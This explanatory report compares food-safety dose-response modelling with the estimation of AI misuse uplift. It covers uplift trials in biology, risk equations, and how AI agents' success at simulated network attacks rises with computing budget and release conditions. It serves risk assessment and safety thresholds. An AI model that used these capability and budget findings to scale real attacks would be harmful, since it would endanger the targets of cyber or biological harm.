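# Dose-response models in food safety and the estimation of AI misuse uplift

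## What is a dose-response model, and what is AI misuse uplift?

A dose-response model is a mathematical function that gives the probability of a particular effect, such as infection or illness, at each dose of a harmful agent. Toxicologists fit these functions for chemicals and radiation, and food safety scientists fit them for microbes. For example, if a meal contains 500 bacteria of a harmful species, the model gives the probability that a person who eats it will fall ill. A dose-response curve is a graph of this probability against the dose.

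AI misuse uplift is a much newer idea than the dose-response model. It is how much AI raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with using other available tools. AI companies, governments and independent researchers worry that an AI model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. But libraries and the internet already hold a good deal of dangerous knowledge, so a model's ability to answer a dangerous question is weak evidence of uplift.

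### The four stages of a food risk assessment

A dose-response model is one part of risk assessment, a procedure that took its present shape in the United States, where regulators in the 1970s had to judge hundreds of chemicals that might cause cancer at low doses. Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, recounts how federal agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they relied on different statistical assumptions, and how industry and public interest groups both sued. The National Academy of Sciences studied the problem at the direction of Congress and the Food and Drug Administration, and published a report in 1983 that regulators still call the Red Book. Its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides the work into hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization.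 It also distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it.

The Red Book dealt mainly with chemicals and cancer. Assessing microbes requires some changes because bacteria can multiply in warm food, die during cooking and spread from person to person. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards under two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Its *Principles and Guidelines for the Conduct of Microbiological Risk Assessment* (1999) apply nearly the same four stages to microbes in food. They include the dose-response model in a broader stage, hazard characterization, which also covers how severe an illness is and how long it lasts. The current manual, FAO and WHO's *Microbiological Risk Assessment Guidance for Food* (2021),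 keeps this arrangement.

Suppose a cook cuts up raw chicken and then slices lettuce on the same board. In hazard identification, assessors name the microbe and the food, mostly by reading existing evidence. Raw chicken often carries Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, and lettuce is usually eaten raw, so cooking won't kill any bacteria it picks up from the board.

Exposure assessment covers how often the bacteria reach a plate of salad and how many of them a portion contains. The number at the moment of eating is the one that counts, so assessors follow the food from the farm through the slaughterhouse, the shop and the refrigerator to the cutting board, estimating growth and death along the way. Suppose they conclude that one such salad in a hundred carries bacteria, about five hundred to a portion. (The figures in this example are invented.)

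The next step is hazard characterization. Assessors might find from the dose-response curve that a dose of 500 gives a 10% chance of illness. They would also note that most people recover within days, and that small children and people with weak immune systems may fare worse.

Risk characterization combines the earlier findings to estimate the risk. If one salad in a hundred carries the bacteria and one in ten people who eat those salads falls ill, there is one illness per thousand salads. A city that eats a million such salads a year should expect about a thousand cases. The assessors also describe how uncertain the estimate is and why. Under the Codex guidelines, they compare it with independent records of human illness wherever possible. Risk managers decide whether a thousand cases is too many.

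### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Any statement about uplift needs a baseline, which is the rate of attempts, success or harm without the AI model in question. For the chance of success, subtracting the baseline rate from the rate with AI gives the change in percentage points, and dividing the rate with AI by the baseline rate gives the change as a risk ratio.

The risk ratio and the risk difference can leave very different impressions. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 0.2 percentage points. "AI triples the chance of success" and "AI helps two more people in every thousand succeed" describe the same result. If AI instead raises the chance from 50% to 70%, the ratio is only 1.4, but the difference is 20 percentage points. The first case therefore ranks as the greater danger by ratio, and the second by difference.

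Published studies use both forms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based biology problems. The LLM group was 4.16 times as accurate. That is a large effect, but the ratio alone does not give the difference in percentage points. If the control group's accuracy were 5%, the LLM group's would be about 21%, and if it were 20%, the LLM group's would be about 83%.

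Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the same question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with LLMs and the internet or with the internet alone, and recorded who completed a series of tasks over eight weeks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated what such a result would mean for society. In his scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points and also helps with planning an attack. The table lists some of these figures alongside the invented example.

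| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: success at a rare task | 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 | 3 |
| Hong and colleagues: one routine laboratory task | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues: the core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | +0.85 | about 7 |

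Neither difference in the laboratory trial was statistically significant, and the AI models date from mid-2025, so the trial's figures are more useful as an example of how to measure uplift than as an estimate of current risk. Righetti's figures are judgements rather than observations. Their 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice between subtraction and division. For weapons risks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a common baseline is sources such as internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. Hong and colleagues similarly blocked the control group from using LLMs. A company releasing a new model might prefer to compare it with older models that the public already uses, and would then probably find a smaller uplift. That comparison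 is reasonable in one respect, because withholding the new model does not remove the old ones. But successive releases could each add a little uplift over the previous model and together add a great deal over the internet alone.

### The risk equation

A chance of success is not yet an amount of harm. Risk modellers get from one to the other with a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

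*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to each route of attack separately, subtracting the baseline harm from the harm with AI, and then adds up the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure but splits the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI may lead new people to try and may let existing attackers try more often, and experts can estimate these effects more easily one at a time.

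As a hypothetical example of the equation, suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs $50 million. Expected harm is then $10 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.3% and changes nothing else, expected harm rises to $30 million. The risk ratio is 3, so expected harm triples. The risk difference is 0.2 percentage points, which, multiplied by 200 attempts and $50 million per success, gives $20 million of added harm. A small risk difference can therefore add a little harm or a lot, depending on how many attempts are made and how much damage each success does. Calculating added harm from the risk ratio requires knowing the baseline harm.

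If AI also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would reach $60 million, six times the baseline, but a study of success rates would still find a ratio of 3.

Uplift trials measure the middle term, the probability of success, and usually only part of it. Hong and colleagues gave every participant the same tasks, so their trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack on their own initiative. It also did not measure how much harm a successful attack would cause. The trial covered only part of the probability of success because a real attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and laboratory work is only one part of that chain. Anterola and colleagues calculate the probability that a whole chain succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded.

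The terms that trials leave out may matter a lot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the total risk above the baseline. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. These estimates are tentative, and the researchers advise against using them for decisions. Righetti likewise assumes that AI would double the share of science graduates who try such an attack in a given year, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. No trial has measured that number, and it is hard to see how one could.

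### Why compare the two fields?

The salad example has the same form as the risk equation. The number of salads eaten corresponds to the number of attempts, the chance of illness per salad to the probability of success, and the severity of the illness to the harm per success. A dose-response model and an uplift trial both help estimate the probability term, because each links an exposure to a probability of harm. Neither literature draws this parallel, which is this report's own, and it is loose in places. For instance, a dose-response curve covers every dose, while an uplift trial compares only two conditions, with AI and without.

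The more practical reason for the comparison is that both groups of estimators have very little direct data. Nobody can ethically feed people a deadly microbe to see how many die, or give attackers an AI model to see how many succeed. In 1983, the National Academies committee described how toxicologists dealt with this problem. A typical animal test gave one group the highest dose the animals could tolerate, a second group half that dose and a third none. Regulators then had to extend a curve from those few points to the far lower doses that people encounter. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by 1%, while regulators often cared about risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

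People who estimate AI misuse are in a similar position but have less experience. Murray and colleagues found that incident reports were too scarce for robust statistics, and that uplift studies were expensive and quickly went out of date. They base their estimates on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI) and on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The Codex guidelines also allow expert elicitation when no dose-response relationship is known.

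### Earlier comparisons

Researchers looking for models of how to manage AI risk usually turn to other industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as the common sources. Food appears occasionally. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, argues for regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs, using the example of lead in food, which can do slow damage in amounts too small to notice at a single meal. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws lessons from food testing but adds that food safety rests on more than a century of research, which AI safety lacks. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, discuss food more fully, alongside nuclear energy, drugs and aviation. They examine the institutional questions of who sets the acceptable level of risk,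 who must prove that a product meets it, and who inspects, but not the mathematics of dose and illness.

Other researchers have borrowed from public health. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) likens AI systems to pathogens because the number of people in contact with them is unknown, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. A rise in reported incidents could therefore reflect more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per unit of use, and only the last resembles a dose-response relationship. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts statistical tools from disease surveillance to the same problem, but its incidents come from the news media, which favour dramatic cases.

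In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) come closest to using the language of dose and response. They treat AI as an exposure, like air pollution, and distinguish a person's own use of AI from the algorithms that affect everyone, such as those that rank the news or handle insurance claims. They also warn that the dose-response curve may not rise steadily, since moderate use could do good and extreme use could do harm. But they study the health of people who live with AI, for example whether long use of chatbots leads to depression in teenagers, and their framework does not cover people who use AI to attack others.

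Bogen makes the broadest case for learning from the regulation of chemicals and radiation, drawing mainly on its politics. Assessors lack data at low doses, so they must assume something about the shape of the curve, and in her words "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". She wants AI policy to keep the Red Book's separation of assessment from management, so that companies and officials have to state openly how much risk they accept. That advice applies to misuse estimates with little change, although she is mostly concerned with harms that build up slowly. She also grants that the analogy is limited, because the set of chemicals is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while new AI models keep appearing and a minor change can alter a model's safety.

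No published work appears to apply microbial dose-response models to AI misuse. FAO and WHO exclude deliberate contamination of food from the main international manual for food safety scientists, so the manual does not explain how to apply the microbial method to intentional harm.

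## How does a food safety model turn a dose into a chance of illness?

The salad example assumed that 500 bacteria make a person ill one time in ten. Assessors can rarely look up such a figure, because experiments and outbreak investigations cover only a few doses, usually high ones, while most contaminated meals contain few microbes. Instead, they calculate it from an equation, usually the exponential model or the beta-Poisson model. Both models follow from a few assumptions about what happens to microbes after a person swallows them.

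### The exponential model

Suppose a pot of soup contains an average of d bacteria per bowl. If the bacteria are scattered at random, the number in a bowl follows a Poisson distribution, so a bowl contains exactly n bacteria with probability e^(−d)·d^n/n!. When d is 1, about 37% of bowls contain none, 37% contain one and 26% contain two or more.

The bacteria then meet stomach acid, bile, the resident microbes of the gut and the immune system. Single-hit models assume that each bacterium has the same probability r of surviving all of these and starting an infection, independently of the others. One survivor is enough because it can multiply. Each bacterium fails with probability 1 − r, so if a person swallows n of them, all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, and the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − r)^n. In 2003 guidelines, FAO and WHO judged single-hit models the most plausible and defensible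 choice for microbes, and the agencies have since rejected the older idea of a minimal infective dose.

It remains to average over the bowls. If the number of bacteria swallowed is Poisson with mean d, and each survives independently with probability r, then the number of survivors is also Poisson, with mean r·d. The probability of no survivors is exp(−r·d), and the chance of infection is therefore

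P = 1 − exp(−r·d)

This is the exponential model. Multiplying 1 − (1 − r)^n by the Poisson probability of n and summing over every n gives the same answer. To reproduce the salad figure of 10% at a dose of 500, r must be about one in 4,750. The model then gives about 1% at a dose of 50 and 65% at a dose of 5,000.

At low doses the curve is almost a straight line, P ≈ r·d, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. If a thousand people swallow one bacterium each, about as many will get ill as if a hundred people swallow ten each. Very small doses can therefore cause a large share of all illness, because so many people are exposed to them.

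Microbes often stick together, which violates the Poisson assumption and can distort the measured dose. FAO and WHO give the example of norovirus, a common cause of vomiting. The estimated ID50, the dose at which half of those exposed become infected, was 1,015 genome copies for clumped virus and 18 viruses once the clumps were broken up.

### The beta-Poisson model

With only one adjustable number, r, the exponential model can't fit the data for many microbes. In experiments from 1971, reproduced in an FAO introduction to dose-response modelling, volunteers swallowed cholera bacteria with bicarbonate to neutralise their stomach acid. At a dose of 1,000 bacteria, three out of four volunteers responded. The exponential model can match that result if r is about one in 720, but it then predicts that a dose of 10,000 would leave only one person in a million unaffected. Two of the 13 volunteers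 who received that dose showed no response, and two of the 23 who swallowed a million bacteria also showed none.

An obvious explanation is that r differs between people, or between strains of the microbe. The beta-Poisson model lets r follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). To get the chance of infection for a randomly chosen person, modellers average 1 − exp(−r·d) over this distribution. The exact result involves a special function, the Kummer confluent hypergeometric function, which is awkward to compute. Most assessors use a simpler formula instead:

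P ≈ 1 − (1 + d/β)^(−α)

The simpler formula comes from replacing the beta distribution with a gamma distribution that has almost the same shape when r is nearly always small. Averaging exp(−r·d) over the gamma distribution gives exactly (1 + d/β)^(−α). A gamma distribution has no upper limit, so it allows values of r above 1, which are impossible for a probability. This matters little when β is much larger than both α and 1.

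Outside those conditions, the formula can give impossible answers. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and an average dose of 0.1 microbes per portion, it gives a 31% chance of infection, although fewer than 10% of people have swallowed a microbe. Teunis and Havelaar (2000) pointed out in *The Beta Poisson Dose‐Response Model Is Not a Single‐Hit Model* that the exact model can never give a chance of infection higher than the chance of exposure. They found that the two versions differ only modestly for many data sets, and most at low doses. Errors can become very large when assessors calculate the uncertainty around the curve, or when the data include few low doses.

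For the cholera experiments, the best-fitting curve has α = 0.25 and β = 16.2. It gives about a 40% chance of illness at a dose of 100, a dose none of the volunteers received.

Many of these curves give the chance of infection, and not everyone who becomes infected feels ill. Assessors usually multiply the chance of infection by a constant to get the chance of illness. For Campylobacter, the microbe in the salad example, FAO and WHO use α = 0.21 and β = 59.95 for infection, and in the underlying data 29 of 89 infected people, about a third, fell ill. At a dose of 500 the chance of infection is 37%, so the chance of illness is about 12%, close to the invented figure of 10%.

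### A curve for Salmonella

Salmonella is a useful example because its dose-response curve is based on outbreaks from ordinary meals. For a 2002 risk assessment, FAO and WHO gathered 33 outbreak reports, 23 of which included a usable dose and counts of the people exposed and the people who fell ill. The assessors dropped three because they could not determine the immune status of the people exposed, which left 20. Eleven of the 20 came from Japan, where the government advises large kitchens to freeze a 50-gram portion of every ingredient and dish for at least two weeks. When people fall ill, investigators can thaw the samples and count the bacteria.

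The assessors fitted the beta-Poisson formula to these outbreaks and obtained α = 0.1324 and β of about 51.4. Here the response is illness itself, so the curve needs no second step. With β = 51.43, the value in the current manual, the chance of illness from an average dose of 100 cells is

P = 1 − (1 + 100/51.43)^(−0.1324) = 1 − 2.944^(−0.1324) ≈ 13%

The same calculation gives a 0.25% chance of illness at a dose of 1 cell and a 50% chance at 10,000 cells. Setting P to one half and solving for the dose gives β·(2^(1/α) − 1), or about 9,600 cells, as the dose at which half of people fall ill. This dose is a poor guide to where the danger starts, because a dose a hundred times smaller still makes more than one person in ten ill.

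The curve fits the outbreak data only roughly. In one outbreak, hamburgers with about 17 cells per serving made 1% of diners ill, while in another, egg salad with about 25 cells made 27% ill. Because the outbreaks varied more than chance alone would explain, no single curve passed a statistical test of fit. The assessors instead drew new values for the uncertain doses and case counts about 5,000 times and fitted a curve to each set. They also acknowledged that weaker strains may rarely cause outbreaks and so be missing from the data.

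### Why variation flattens the curve

The Salmonella curve rises only from 33% to 63% between doses of 1,000 and 100,000. If every person had the same r, the same hundredfold increase in dose would take the risk from moderate to near certainty.

A simplified population shows why. Suppose one person in ten is vulnerable, with r = 1/100, and the other nine are hardy, with r = 1/100,000. A dose of 1,000 infects nearly all of the vulnerable people but only 1% of the hardy ones, or about 11% of the population. Doubling the dose barely changes the total, because nearly all the vulnerable people are already infected and few of the hardy ones are infected even at the higher dose. The total passes 60% only when the dose approaches 100,000. In a uniform population with the same average r, about one in a thousand, a dose of 1,000 would already infect 64% of people. The two populations differ greatly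 in the middle of the curve, but at a dose of 1 both have a risk of about 0.1%.

Pérez-Reche (2024) proved the general result for small values of r in *Impact of heterogeneity on infection probability*: if the average r stays the same, more variation between hosts lowers the average chance of infection and makes the curve less steep at the median dose. Variation among the microbes in one person's meal raises that person's chance of infection if the average r stays the same. Two microbes with a 10% chance each infect a person 19% of the time, while one with no chance and one with a 20% chance do so 20% of the time. But if every microbe's r is drawn independently from the same distribution, the differences cancel out across many people. Only variation shared by all the microbes in a meal, such as differences in the person's immunity or the strain's virulence, flattens the curve.

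The Salmonella parameters imply that risk is spread far more unequally than in the simplified population. Taken literally, they give an average r of about one in 390 but a median of about one in 15,000, and the most vulnerable tenth of cases accounts for roughly three quarters of the risk at a dose of one cell. This spread should not be read as a measurement of human immunity, because the outbreaks also differed in strain, in food and in how accurately investigators knew the dose, and pooling unlike outbreaks would flatten the curve even if everyone were equally vulnerable. When the assessors looked directly for a more vulnerable group, mostly by comparing children under five with everyone else, they found too little evidence to give the groups separate curves.

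The cause of the variation in r also matters. Brouwer, Weir and colleagues (2017), in *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models*, ask whether a modeller should treat three exposures of 100 microbes as three separate risks or as one dose of 300. On the Salmonella curve, three separate risks of 13% combine to 35%, but a single dose of 300 gives only 22%. If r depends on the person, 22% is right, because someone who resisted the first meal is probably hardy and will probably resist the next. If r depends on the strain, and each meal brings a new one, 35% is right. The curve alone can't show which figure is right, because its parameters are the same in both cases.

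### Curves that agree in the middle and part at the ends

Suppose an assessor knew only that a dose of about 9,600 Salmonella cells makes half of all people ill, and chose the exponential model. For the curve to pass through that point, r must be 0.693/9,600, or about one in 14,000.

| Average dose | Beta-Poisson | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0072% | 35 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.072% | 32 |
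| 100 | 13% | 0.72% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 7.0% | 4.7 |
| 9,600 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 99.9% | 0.6 |

If a million people each ate a portion with an average of one cell, the beta-Poisson model would predict about 2,500 illnesses and the exponential model about 72. The predictions differ because risk at low doses depends on the average r, which a vulnerable minority raises far above the median. The midpoint of the curve, where half of people fall ill, depends instead on how hardy a typical person is, and the exponential model's r of one in 14,000 is close to the median r in the beta-Poisson model. Variation between people therefore raises the low-dose risk if the midpoint is held fixed. If the low-dose risk is held fixed instead, variation lowers the chance of illness at middle doses.

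The outbreak data cover enough doses to rule out the exponential curve. In one outbreak, a peanut sauce with about 50 cells per serving made 16% of people ill, where the exponential curve predicts 0.4%. A small experiment near the midpoint would not have ruled it out. If ten volunteers each received 5,000 cells and ten others each received 20,000, the beta-Poisson curve would predict about 4.6 and 5.5 illnesses, and the exponential curve about 3.0 and 7.6. Chance alone often moves the count in a group of ten by one or two, so the results could easily fit either curve, even though the two curves differ by a factor of 35 in the risk they predict from a single cell.

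Published models of Salmonella have disagreed by more than that. The 2002 assessment compared its own curve with earlier ones from the United States, Canada and an academic thesis. At a dose of 1,000 cells, their estimates of the chance of illness ranged from 7% to 81%, a factor of 12, but at one cell they ranged from 0.01% to 9%, a factor of about 900. The choice of equation explains only part of this disagreement. The lowest estimate and one of the middle ones both came from beta-Poisson curves, the first fitted to healthy male volunteers and the second to outbreaks, and the high American estimates relied on data for a different bacterium, Shigella. At one cell, the middle 95% of the refitted outbreak curves span only about 0.21% to 0.32%, so an assessor who reported that range alone would leave out most of the uncertainty.

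Other comparisons hold the data fixed and change only the equation. In *Comparison of Six Dose‐Response Models for Use with Food‐Borne Pathogens*, Holcomb, Smith and colleagues (1999) fitted competing models to four published data sets, two for Shigella and one each for Campylobacter and the typhoid bacterium, and calculated the dose that would affect 1% of people. Within each data set, the models' estimates of that dose differed by a factor of between ten and a billion. Some of that spread probably reflects poor fits, because only one model, the three-parameter Weibull-gamma, could fit all four data sets.

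Brouwer and colleagues fitted seven dose-response functions to experimental data on Cryptosporidium, a parasite that spreads through water. They then simulated an outbreak in a community of 1,000 people, starting from one infected person who contaminates the environment, and changed only the dose-response function between runs. Poor fit cannot explain their result, because all seven functions matched the experimental data about equally well. In the table below, the middle column follows from their fitted parameters, and the last column gives their simulation results.

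| Function | Chance of infection at an average dose of 0.01 | Share of people infected in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | practically zero | 0% |
| Hill-n | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Exponential | 0.0040% | 75% |
| Beta-Poisson, exact or approximate | 0.0047% | 84% |
| Hill-1 | 0.0072% | 96% |
| Weibull | 0.019% | 99% |

The average dose never exceeded one parasite per exposure in any run, so the outbreak depended entirely on a part of the curve that the experiment had barely tested. Brouwer and colleagues chose some uncertain settings so that the exponential and beta-Poisson models would produce reasonable outbreaks. Other settings would have given different totals, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the same experimental data were compatible with both no outbreak and one that reached nearly everybody.

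Knowledge of biology helps rule out some of the functions. The log-normal, Weibull and Hill-n functions come from a tradition in toxicology which assumes that each person has a tolerance, a dose they can take without effect. They do not describe microbes that act one at a time. For cholera, these three functions imply that a single bacterium would infect between 20% and 40% of people, which Brouwer and colleagues consider unrealistic. Without them, the simulated Cryptosporidium outbreaks range only from 75% to 96%. This narrower range comes from the single-hit assumptions rather than from data, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

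Modellers still have to make this choice. Hridoy, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite the same finding in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens*, a study of a fungal disease of snakes. They compare a straight line, an exponential curve and an approximate beta-Poisson curve, all with the same slope at the lowest doses. The curves therefore agree at tiny doses and separate at intermediate ones, the reverse of the Salmonella comparison.

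Someone estimating AI misuse must extrapolate in a similar way, from tasks that many novices complete to attacks that almost nobody completes. A good fit on the easier tasks would be weak evidence about the rare successes, and no established theory narrows the choice of curve as the single-hit theory does for microbes. For microbes, FAO and WHO advise assessors to start with models that make biological sense, then compare how well they fit. If several remain plausible, assessors can run the whole risk assessment with each one, or combine the models by giving each a probability weight.

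## What plays the part of the dose when the agent is an AI model?

The curves in the previous section all have the number of microbes swallowed on the horizontal axis. For AI misuse, three quantities could serve as the dose: how capable the model is, how much a person uses it, and how freely people can obtain it. The amount of use is the closest match. Capability is more like the virulence of a bacterial strain, which affects how much harm a given number of cells can do, and availability is part of exposure. AI companies mostly set their safety thresholds by capability, but the risk from a model of a given capability can vary widely with who can get it and how much they use it.

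### How capable the model is

Murray and colleagues come closest to drawing a dose-response curve with capability as the dose. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty, then ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to complete a given step of an attack. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and the modellers draw a curve through the answers.

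The horizontal axis of that curve is only a ranking. A microbiologist can halve a dose by diluting it, but the twentieth task in a ranking is not twice as hard as the tenth, and no point on the axis corresponds to zero. The rule that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk therefore has no counterpart for capability. A few benchmarks have a natural unit. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, comes with records of how long it took people to first solve each exercise, so a model's level could be given in minutes or hours of human work. Most benchmarks lack such records. Murray and colleagues instead have a language model rank the tasks and compare the result with a ranking by experts.

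They also assume that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true of real models. According to an analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but its lead in finding the flaws was less clear. The comparison between models also depends on the endpoint chosen. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed 22 steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The average number of steps doesn't show this gap, though with so few attempts the gap may be due to chance.

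Greater capability need not mean greater risk. Murray and colleagues would like a formula that converts capability directly into risk, but they consider it infeasible because the relationship is too complex. One complication is that an attack can require several steps to succeed. Suppose an attack needs a planning step that succeeds half the time and a physical step that succeeds one time in a hundred. A model that makes the planning perfect raises the chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%, which is the most that better planning can achieve. Anterola and colleagues expect a similar limit for biological attacks, where AI helps mostly with information, as long as the steps that require physical work and hands-on skill remain very hard.

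The user is another complication. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats an AI capability as neutral in itself and risky only through what a person intends and does. Likewise, a highly virulent foodborne strain causes illness only if someone consumes it.

### How much a person uses it

Researchers can measure use of an AI model by the number of questions a person asks, the hours spent, the money paid for computing, or the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Each measure starts at zero and can be doubled or halved.

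The clearest evidence on how success changes with use comes from AI agents that carry out simulated attacks on their own. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the 32-step network attack with different computing budgets. Anterola and colleagues report that performance in these tests rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The gain was probably in the number of steps completed. Anterola and colleagues describe it as a rise in the probability of success, but their table lists no complete attack by any model released before April 2026.

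On a logarithmic trend, each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of completed steps. A model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gained 59% from a tenfold increase would complete about 16 with 100 million and, if the trend continued, about 22 with a billion. The trend cannot hold at every budget. It gives four steps at 1 million tokens but fewer than zero at 100,000, and at large enough budgets it exceeds the total of 32 steps.

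The Salmonella curve is also roughly logarithmic over its middle range. Between 100 and 100,000 cells, each tenfold increase in the dose adds 13 to 20 percentage points to the chance of illness. At low doses, though, it is almost a straight line through zero. A logarithmic trend at very large budgets is therefore a poor guide to results at small ones, such as an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

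A capability score means little without a stated budget, because performance depends on the budget. Anterola and colleagues apply this point to safety thresholds. A model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might do so with more, so a threshold with no stated budget is too lenient towards people who can pay for extra computing. Microbiologists avoid this ambiguity by describing a strain by its ID50, the dose that infects half of those exposed. An AI counterpart would be the budget at which a model completes an attack half the time. Based on ten attempts per model, that budget was somewhat below 100 million tokens for Mythos Preview and above 100 million for GPT-5.5. This measure would share the main weakness of the ID50, which is a poor guide to risk at low doses.

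Running an agent repeatedly is another way to use more computing, and the single-hit formula, 1 − (1 − r)^n, applies almost directly, with attempts in place of microbes. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Independence is a strong assumption, because if a network has no flaw that the agent can find, a hundred attempts will fail just as one does. Differences between targets flatten the curve, as differences between people do in the beta-Poisson model.

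More use does not always bring more success. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares spending on Cybench with spending on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work. The researchers worked out which completed runs would still have succeeded under a smaller budget, although an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently. On Cybench, success rose unevenly with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not reliably do better.

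The number of tokens measures how much a person used a chatbot, but not how much it helped them. A user who reads a thousand useless answers may get less help than one who asks a single good question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore recommends that researchers watch and document how participants use the AI system. Participants in a trial also usually decide how much to use it, which makes the effect of use hard to isolate.

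*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an experiment on AI companionship, avoided that problem because the researchers set the dose themselves. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager for a relationship with the user. People generally preferred a relationship-seeking AI, but a very eager one put them off, so the curve did not rise steadily. The AI's appeal also faded with repeated use, even as people became more distressed at parting from it. The dose was the strength of a personality trait, so the results are not evidence about misuse, but they do show that a response to AI can fall as the dose rises, which none of the microbial curves allows.

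### How freely people can obtain it

A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a private copy. It can sell access through an application programming interface (API), through which customers send requests to the company's computers, and it can add safety filters or accept only vetted customers. It can also keep the model for internal use.

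Anterola and colleagues assign each release option an exposure scalar, the harm that AI enables under that option divided by the harm it enables under public API access. The scalar has no unit, and its value for public API access is 1. The scalar for open weights can exceed 1 because users can copy the model, modify it and remove its safety measures. The table gives some of their values for cybercrime and the yearly harm they calculate for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

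| Release condition | Least skilled attackers | Middle tier | State-level attackers | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

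They break the scalar down as follows:

exposure scalar = access × capability retained × throughput × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Vetting excludes most low-skilled criminals, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. For vetted access, Anterola and colleagues therefore set the access term at 0.01 for the least skilled attackers and near 1 for states. They assumed all of these values rather than measuring them. They calculate that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any company has reached it.

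In the salad example, the access term corresponds to the share of salads that carry bacteria. If half as many salads are contaminated, half as many people fall ill, whatever the shape of the dose-response curve. A limit on throughput, however, may also reduce the computing behind each attack, which is more like halving the number of bacteria in every salad. On the logarithmic trend above, cutting the budget from 100 million tokens to 10 million lowers the number of completed steps from 16 to 10, a fall of less than 40%. Under the formula, the same cut would reduce harm by 90%, apart from leakage. Completed steps are not the same as harm, and the chance of finishing the whole attack might fall more steeply. But the formula is reliable only if a limit on throughput reduces the number of attacks and leaves each one as strong as before.

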